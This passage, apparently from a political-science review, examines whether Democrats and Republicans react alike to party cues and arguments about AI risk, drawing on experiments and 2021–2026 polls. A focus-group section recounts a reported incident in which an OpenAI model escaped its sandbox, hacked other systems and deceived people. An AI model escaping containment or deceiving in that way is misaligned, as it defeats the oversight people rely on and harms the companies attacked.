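The argument raises support by five points in each party, whether or not people know Trump's position, so the cue accounts for the whole increase in the partisan gap. Republicans who receive both messages are less supportive than those who receive neither, and a researcher who compared only those groups would wrongly conclude that the argument had backfired. Comparing Republicans who receive both messages with those who receive only the cue isolates the argument's effect. If loyalty to Trump had made Republicans ignore the argument, support would be 40% in both of these two groups.

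### Arguments against the reader's own leader

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) used this four-group design in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. In September 2021, they surveyed more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Trump or Biden in 2020. Each participant gave opinions on five of 24 policy issues, using a seven-point agreement scale. Before answering, participants saw their own leader's position, a message with arguments and evidence against that position, both, or neither.

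For example, some Trump voters learned that Trump favoured interrogating terrorism suspects with techniques such as waterboarding. The opposing message cited a 2014 Senate report's conclusion that these techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence.

Both the cues and the messages changed opinions, and the cues often had the larger effect. But across issues and demographic groups, the messages moved people by a similar amount whether or not they had just learned that their leader disagreed. Participants seemed to treat their leader's position and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence, although David Rand and Ben Tappin write in MIT IDE's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* that they had expected the cues to make people less receptive.

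Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, obtained the same results from the original data, and the results held up in several further checks. An error in the analysis is therefore unlikely, but a new sample might still respond differently. Tappin and McKay's later finding that policy information weakens party cues is consistent with these results. Suppose Trump's opposition lowers Republican support by 10 points among people who have not read the argument but by only 8 among those who have. If the argument adds 5 points without the cue, it must add 7 with it.

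These results are strong evidence against the idea that a leader's position stops people from listening. They are weaker evidence on whether the same argument moves both parties equally. Participants read arguments against their own leader's position, so Republicans and Democrats read opposing arguments on issues where Trump and Biden disagreed.

The cues were also simpler than those in ordinary politics. *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), a press release about the study, notes that the leaders' positions came without the justifications and talking points that partisan media often supply. A Republican who hears that Trump dismisses AI risk may also hear claims that the people warning about it are wrong or dishonest. Those claims could weaken the warnings in a way that a bare statement of Trump's position does not.

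### Messengers and party labels in experiments on technology

Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, applied this kind of experiment to AI. In a representative American survey, they randomly varied what a media message said and who delivered it, then measured support for regulating AI. The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, job losses and the social effects of language models, but not catastrophe. This design can separate the effect of a message from the effect of its source, though the published summary gives no results.

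*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment testing whether partisans would discount bad news about their own side. Some participants read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, and others read about deceptive uses by Republican candidates. The researchers also asked whether regulation should focus on safety or innovation, and whether to stop the development and use of powerful AI immediately. In a sample of 1,477 people who on average liked Republicans far more than Democrats, 41% supported stopping it. Participants learned how a party's candidates had behaved, but not where the party stood on AI policy.

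Solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, is a useful comparison because, like AI, it is an unfamiliar and potentially dangerous technology. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* describes an experiment in which respondents received information from a messenger in their own party or the other one. The table shows average support on a scale from 0 to 10.

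| Respondents | Messenger from the other party | Messenger from their own party | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.48 | 3.85 | +0.37 |
| Democrats | 5.54 | 5.95 | +0.41 |

Democrats and Republicans responded almost equally to hearing from their own side. But when everyone hears from the same politician, only one party hears from its own side, so the gap between the parties depends on the politician's party. With a Democratic messenger, Democrats averaged 5.95 and Republicans 3.48, a gap of 2.47 points. With a Republican messenger, the gap was 1.69 points. A warning about AI might likewise narrow the gap if it came from a Republican and widen it if it came from a Democrat.

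The messenger's party affected trust about three times as much as it affected support. Republicans trusted a messenger from their own party 1.03 points more, and Democrats 1.26 points more. Researchers who measured only trust in an AI warning could therefore overestimate how much the messenger's party changes beliefs.

A direct test for AI would use the four-group design, with a catastrophe argument as the message and Trump's dismissal of the danger as the cue. If the argument alone moved Republicans by 0.2 standard deviations and the cue halved that effect, researchers would need about 12,500 Republicans to detect the difference. They would need about 4,500 if they also measured beliefs beforehand and the before and after answers correlated at 0.8. Testing whether the cue changes Democrats' response to the argument would require a similar number of Democrats.

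### Company leaders and a real incident

Leaders of AI companies are among the best-known people warning of catastrophe. Engagious, a research firm, tested their warnings in July and August 2026 with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show which passages they like or dislike.

The July script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three leaders with an account of an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and engaged in deception. Its victims included Hugging Face, another AI company. Most participants had not heard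 of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizeable persuasive effect and made future dangers seem plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

One explanation is that the two scripts required different kinds of trust. To believe the first, listeners had to accept a prediction from people with a financial interest in AI. The second described something that had already happened, so listeners could distrust Altman completely and still conclude that AI systems can escape human control. It may have been more convincing to people who distrusted OpenAI, since it reflected badly on the company.

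But Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising, which participants liked better. It also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Engagious did not randomly assign groups to the scripts, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the incident. Participants also heard one another's reactions, and Engagious does not report how many took part or how far each group moved.

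The tests are therefore useful mainly for learning what people object to and which messages are worth testing in a proper experiment. They suggest that a concrete incident can appeal to both sides, but they do not show that it changes their views equally.

In the first round, participants supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The proposals tested in August included government safety tests, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

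### Telling people that a chatbot is biased

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a randomised test of distrust, although its subject was economics. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the view most academic economists hold, without inventing evidence.

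Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

- The control group saw a waiting screen with no information.
- A second group read that AI systems may be biased, with no mention of a political direction.
- A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's side.
- A fourth read the same warning, along with facts that linked Altman to the other party and a photograph of him with Trump or with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House.

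Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the control group, but by only 0.86 points in the fourth group, which received the strongest warning. That warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The shorter political warning reduced it by 23%, and the general warning made almost no difference. The strongest warning also reduced the share of people who abandoned the misconception completely, from 34% to 22%.

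The warning appeared to weaken persuasion more among Democrats, but the difference between the parties was not significant (p = 0.40). Republicans in the control group were already more likely to think ChatGPT was biased against them, so they may have learned less from the warning. The experiment was too small to show that the parties reacted equally. The strongest warning had an overall effect of 0.22 standard deviations, but with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the experiment could reliably detect only a party difference of about 0.3 or more.

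These results seem to conflict with those of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, who found that arguments were not measurably less persuasive when participants learned that their leader disagreed. But the two experiments gave people different kinds of information. Knowing that Trump supports waterboarding doesn't help people judge whether a Senate report is accurate, whereas a claim that ChatGPT is politically slanted is directly about the messenger's reliability. People may discount an argument when they distrust its source, but not simply because their own leader rejects its conclusion.

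### Partisan motive or reasonable distrust

The 28% reduction does not by itself show a partisan motive, because someone who learns that ChatGPT favours the other side has reason to be cautious even if they care only about being right.

The conversation transcripts give some support to the motivated account. After the strongest warning, participants wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT, which DiGiuseppe and Robison consider closest to what theories of directional motivated reasoning predict. But a careful customer who has heard that a salesperson is dishonest will also ask harder questions. Participants were resisting, but they could have been doing so out of either loyalty or caution.

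People whose misconception was unusual for their party offer a more informative comparison. For example, a Republican who believes that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing might read that ChatGPT leans left, then see it argue against rent control, a policy more popular on the left. A reader concerned only with accuracy should find the argument more credible because it goes against the supposed slant. Yet DiGiuseppe and Robison report that, after they accounted for such mismatches, the warnings still weakened persuasion.

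That is difficult to explain as a careful correction for political slant. Participants may have disliked taking advice from the other side, or they may have followed a simpler rule of not trusting a biased source on anything. The failure of the general warning is some evidence against the second explanation, though that warning was also milder. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not randomly assign people's misconceptions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

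The same ambiguity applies to conservatives who reject warnings from AI companies. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported in September that Republicans in Congress distrusted the largest AI companies and dismissed their warnings as a money grab. If company leaders profit from frightening people, listeners have good reason to discount their warnings. Trump made a nearly opposite point that month, asking when leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. If regulation would ruin these companies, their warnings go against their interests and are more credible. Someone who used both arguments to reject the same warning would probably be looking for reasons to reject it.

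Researchers could test this by randomly assigning the conclusion as well as the source. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the risks of AI overblown, and Nvidia also profits from AI. People who distrust company leaders in general should discount both Huang's reassurance and Amodei's warning. That general distrust would not explain why conservatives discounted only the warning or liberals only the reassurance. Either group could be engaging in motivated reasoning, or could already believe the conclusion it accepts, so researchers would also have to measure beliefs beforehand.

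### The cues Americans received in 2026

Politicians sent much stronger signals in September 2026. Amodei called in an essay for slower AI development, and Altman supported the call. On 14 September, Trump responded in a series of social media posts. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

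*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped it with climate change and the Russia investigation, which he also calls hoaxes. His adviser David Sacks had described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Republicans therefore heard both their leader's position and that the people issuing the warnings belonged to the other side, much as DiGiuseppe and Robison told participants that ChatGPT was biased.

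Trump's position in the message might lower Republicans' concern directly without making them less responsive to a new argument, but the attack on the messengers could make the argument less persuasive to them. If a warning would otherwise move both parties by 5 points, a 28% reduction among Republicans would leave them moving 3.6 points. Few experiments could detect that 1.4-point difference. The 28% figure comes from a short conversation about economics, so the reduction for warnings about AI catastrophe could easily be larger or smaller.

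Other Republicans sent different signals. Four days after Trump's posts, Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reported that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers had told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously. Trump then softened his position. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that on 29 September he announced an agreement with AI company leaders that included internal and external reviews of the technology.

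In November, Trump told *60 Minutes* that AI's dangers were manageable and that he did not mind guardrails, but that he did not want regulation to leave the United States far behind China. He was also willing to work with Democrats on safeguards, according to 凤凰网's *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. A Republican who followed Trump closely could therefore have come to oppose talk of catastrophe in September and to accept some precautions by November.

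*How Bad is it?* tested in June 2020 whether Trump's rhetoric changed how serious Republicans thought COVID-19 was, and found no direct evidence that it did. Information critical of the Trump administration's response reduced concern about the virus, a backlash that the researcher had not predicted. Republicans had already become much less concerned between April and June, so they may have absorbed Trump's message before the experiment began. An experiment that shows Republicans the "hoax" remark now could miss its effect for the same reason, even if that effect was large in September.

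Democratic voters had a less definite position to follow, because Democrats in Congress agreed that AI was urgent but not on what to do about it. Trump's posts may have been a cue for Democratic voters too. His endorsement of vaccination in 2020 made Democrats less willing to be vaccinated, so his dismissal of AI risk could make them take it more seriously. Even if polls show that the parties moved apart after September, they cannot show whether Trump's remarks were the reason.

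## Polls of Democrats and Republicans over time

Polls record how opinion changes outside experiments. In *The Rational Public* (1992), the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined about fifty years of American survey questions. They found that when opinion on a policy changed, different groups usually moved in the same direction, at about the same time and by similar amounts. They called this pattern "parallel publics" and attributed it to Americans hearing much the same news and mostly drawing similar conclusions from it.

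### Why trends cannot settle the question

Poll trends alone cannot show whether Democrats and Republicans respond alike to information, because one party may have heard more of it. Unequal exposure can make trends diverge when the parties respond alike, or keep them parallel when the parties respond differently. Suppose a warning about AI raises worry by 5 points among Democrats who hear it and by 10 points among Republicans who hear it, but reaches 60% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans. Average worry then rises by 3 points in both parties.

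People also change parties, which can widen the gap between Democrats and Republicans even if nobody changes their mind about AI. Imagine 100 Democrats, 60 of them worried about AI, and 100 Republicans, 40 of them worried. If ten of the worried Republicans become Democrats, 64% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans are worried, and the gap has grown from 20 points to about 30. Researchers can avoid this problem by interviewing the same people repeatedly and grouping them by the party they started in, but most pollsters draw a new sample each time.

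Even the rules for sorting people into parties affect the results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, counts 115 independents. A later report on AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) counts 162 in the same survey. In the earlier report, 18% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans had not used AI in the past month. In the later one, the figures are 15% and 14%, which shrinks the gap between the parties from six points to one.

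Polls are also imprecise at showing whether one party's opinions changed more than the other's. A pollster who interviews 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans in each of two surveys can reliably detect a difference between the parties' changes only if it is about 12 points or larger. Most effects in the experiments on AI were smaller than that.

### Concern after ChatGPT

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share of Democrats who were more concerned rose roughly 15 points, from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023. The share of Republicans started about 15 points higher, according to Tech Brew (2025), and reached 59% in 2023, a rise of roughly 13 points.

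OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys, and almost everyone who followed the news heard about it. Of all the AI trends, this one looks most like parallel publics. It is consistent with Democrats and Republicans responding similarly to the same news, although the survey question was about AI in daily life, not catastrophe.

Support for regulating AI also rose among elected officials in both parties over this period, more among Republicans than Democrats. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 county, city and township officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

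Support among Democrats had less room to rise, but that explains only part of the difference, because the odds of supporting regulation rose by a factor of 1.75 among Democrats and 2.8 among Republicans. This result supports the weak form of the parallel hypothesis, whatever the reason for the unequal shifts.

### Opposite movements since 2023

In June 2025, Pew found nearly equal levels of concern among Democrats (51%) and Republicans (50%). Since 2023, concern had risen by 5 points among Democrats and fallen by 9 among Republicans.

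Confidence in regulation changed even more. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers to the same questions in 2024 and February 2026. The table shows these results alongside those for the other repeated questions.

| Question | Years | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 2021 to 2023 | 31% to 46% | about 46% to 59% |
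| Same question | 2023 to 2025 | 46% to 51% | 59% to 50% |
| The government should regulate AI (local officials, Hatz and colleagues) | 2022 to 2023 | 75% to 84% | 43% to 68% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center) | 2024 to 2026 | 54% to 74% | 70% to 61% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center) | 2024 to 2026 | 59% to 65% | 60% to 53% |

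Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction in the surveys that span ChatGPT's release, but in opposite directions in those that span Trump's return to office in January 2025. Overall distrust of companies stayed at 59%, so the national figure alone did not show these opposite shifts. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* similarly reports that doubts about federal regulation of AI have been largely steady since 2023.

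The reversal in confidence fits party cues or loyalty to whoever is in power, but the same question wording also came to refer to a different administration. In 2024, "the U.S. government" meant the Biden administration, which had issued an executive order on AI safety. By 2026, it meant the Trump administration, which was committed to little regulation. A Democrat who wanted strict rules had good reason to lose confidence, whatever they thought of Trump as a person.

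Pew's March 2025 survey suggests that the partisan divide depends on who does the regulating. In the survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Greater Republican faith in regulators generally would not explain both results.

### When Republicans became more supportive of AI

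*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) tracks opinion daily, so it can show when opinion turned, which surveys two years apart cannot do. Since April 2024, an automated system has asked 11 new people on Prolific every day how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", on a scale from −3 to +3. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered.

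Average support was higher among Republicans than among Democrats from December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Support changed at significantly different rates in the two parties over the whole period. Jones suggests that people may see more to gain from a powerful technology when their own party controls the government. Republicans may also have liked AI's growing commercial use, and Democrats may have disliked Elon Musk's association with it.

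The timing favours explanations that involve the election, but it is approximate. The system reaches only about 330 people a month, so each party's monthly estimate is rough, and the parties could have crossed somewhat earlier or later. The data also cannot distinguish a reaction to politicians' statements from one to the change of government itself.

Average support among all respondents rose until about April 2025 and then fell. It was 0.99 in the first 30 days of the series and 0.46 in the last 30. The same influences may therefore have kept affecting both parties while the gap between them changed. A partisan gap on this statement also does not establish that the parties differ on extinction.

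### What state legislators disagreed about first

Voters take many of their cues from elected politicians, so it matters which parts of the AI debate divide politicians. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied how four state AI laws passed.

Given a choice between two statements, 76% of Democratic legislators and 70% of Republican legislators said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than something that would not be too difficult to address. They differed more on the remedy, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight.

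The survey included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. The 6-point difference on risk has a standard error of about 8 points, so the real gap could be as large as 20 points. The 29-point difference on regulation is more than three times its standard error, so it is much stronger evidence of a divide.

The four laws show how the same technology could unite or divide a legislature:

- **Idaho, 2019.** A Republican sponsored a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, which some legislators disputed. They then concentrated on letting the public inspect it, and the bill passed unanimously.
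- **Illinois, 2019 and 2021.** Both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Some Republicans opposed a later amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race.
- **Colorado, 2021.** A bill on discrimination in insurance pricing set insurers against civil rights and consumer groups, and passed on a party-line vote.
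- **Colorado, 2022.** A bill restricting facial recognition in schools and policing won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and users of the technology were divided.

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators divided over AI when a bill connected it to an existing party dispute, such as racial justice or the burden of regulation on business. They warn that the early agreement may have been a "pseudo-consensus", because some Republicans may have accepted light rules to prevent stricter ones, while some Democrats saw them as a first step.

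A proposal for a federal licensing agency fits into an old partisan dispute more neatly than a warning about loss of human control does. If voters follow the same path as legislators, Democrats and Republicans should divide widely over regulation before they do over the danger itself. Hatz and colleagues found that pattern among local officials, who disagreed more by party about policies than about AI's effects.

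### Danger, regulation, speed and China in 2026

Polls from 2026 only partly fit that expectation. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no difference in July between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI was risky for society. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from September, found a large difference on whether AI's risks were very serious. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September.

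| Opinion | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison, July | 85% | 84% | 1 point |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
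| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

These questions are worded differently, so the table shows how the size of the gap depends on the question and cannot show change over time. The Wisconsin figure includes people who consider AI "somewhat" or very risky, while YouGov's includes only the most worried. Both results could be correct in the same month if nearly everyone sees some risk but more Democrats consider it severe. An experiment that records only whether people see any risk could therefore miss a difference in how strongly a warning affects each party.

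Majorities of both parties think the government has done too little to regulate AI, but the parties don't support regulation equally. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* says the partisan gap on regulating AI shrinks "to almost nothing", although the Annenberg survey it describes found a gap of 24 points. The gap was far larger on a survey question that named politicians, with 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans saying Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump.

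Worry about AI is separate from willingness to slow its development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that the public wants to slow AI development but not stop it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico poll in which 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down if the United States might then fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially likely to value keeping the lead.

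The AP-NORC poll, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found a similar divide. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider competing with countries like China highly important, while similar shares of both parties gave high priority to keeping AI under human control. A Republican who opposes slowing AI down may therefore be worried about China rather than unconvinced that AI is dangerous.

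In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters, including majorities in every group, preferred careful AI development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. Fox offered a choice between two approaches, whereas Politico asked people to accept a specific drawback, which could explain why the results differ so much.

### After the statements of September 2026

Trump dismissed talk of AI catastrophe as a hoax in mid-September, soon after company leaders called for a slowdown. Some polls seem to show the parties moving apart afterwards. In a survey that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a 5-point gap. The AP-NORC poll of 24 to 28 September found a 22-point gap on a similar question. Republicans were 12 points lower than in the YouGov survey, and Democrats were 5 points higher.

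Party cues could explain this pattern, but so could differences between the polls. YouGov asked whether AI was "advancing too quickly" and AP-NORC whether it was developing "too fast" in the United States. The pollsters also use different recruitment methods and may treat independents who lean towards a party differently. Even YouGov's own results varied. In early May, 71% of all respondents to a similar question said AI was moving too fast, compared with 65% three weeks later.

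Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) offers a better comparison, because it repeated a question about whether people viewed AI favourably. Among Republicans, the favourable share minus the unfavourable share fell from +17 in December 2025 to −1 in September 2026. It then rose to +15 in a survey from 1 to 5 October, which began two days after Trump announced his agreement with AI companies.

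Among all Americans, net favourability rose from −9 in September to +1 in October. If Republicans were two fifths of the sample, it must have risen by about 6 points among everyone else, compared with 16 among Republicans. This 10-point difference could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 9 points if each survey had about 1,000 respondents. If the difference is real, it suggests a shift common to both groups plus an additional partisan one.

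Navigator dates the earlier survey only to September, so it could have taken place before or after Trump's posts. Favourability also covers everything people like or dislike about AI, so Republicans could have come to like it more because of the president's agreement with the companies, or because of a useful new product, without changing their view of extinction risk. None of these polls asked Democrats and Republicans the same question about catastrophe before and after the September statements, so they do not show that the parties diverged on it.

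Trump's cue may also not have fully reached his supporters. In the *Trump and AI* survey, conducted just after his "hoax" posts, 77% of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy and 42% were not sure. Asked whether Trump cared more about innovation or safety in AI, 42% of Republicans chose innovation, 28% chose safety and 30% were not sure. Republicans who believe that he puts safety first might become more cautious about AI out of loyalty to him.

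Voters also had no settled view of which party was better on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a *New York Times*/Siena poll in mid-September. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead 42% to 29%. The parties were nearly tied in the AP-NORC poll, where the largest group, 39%, trusted neither.
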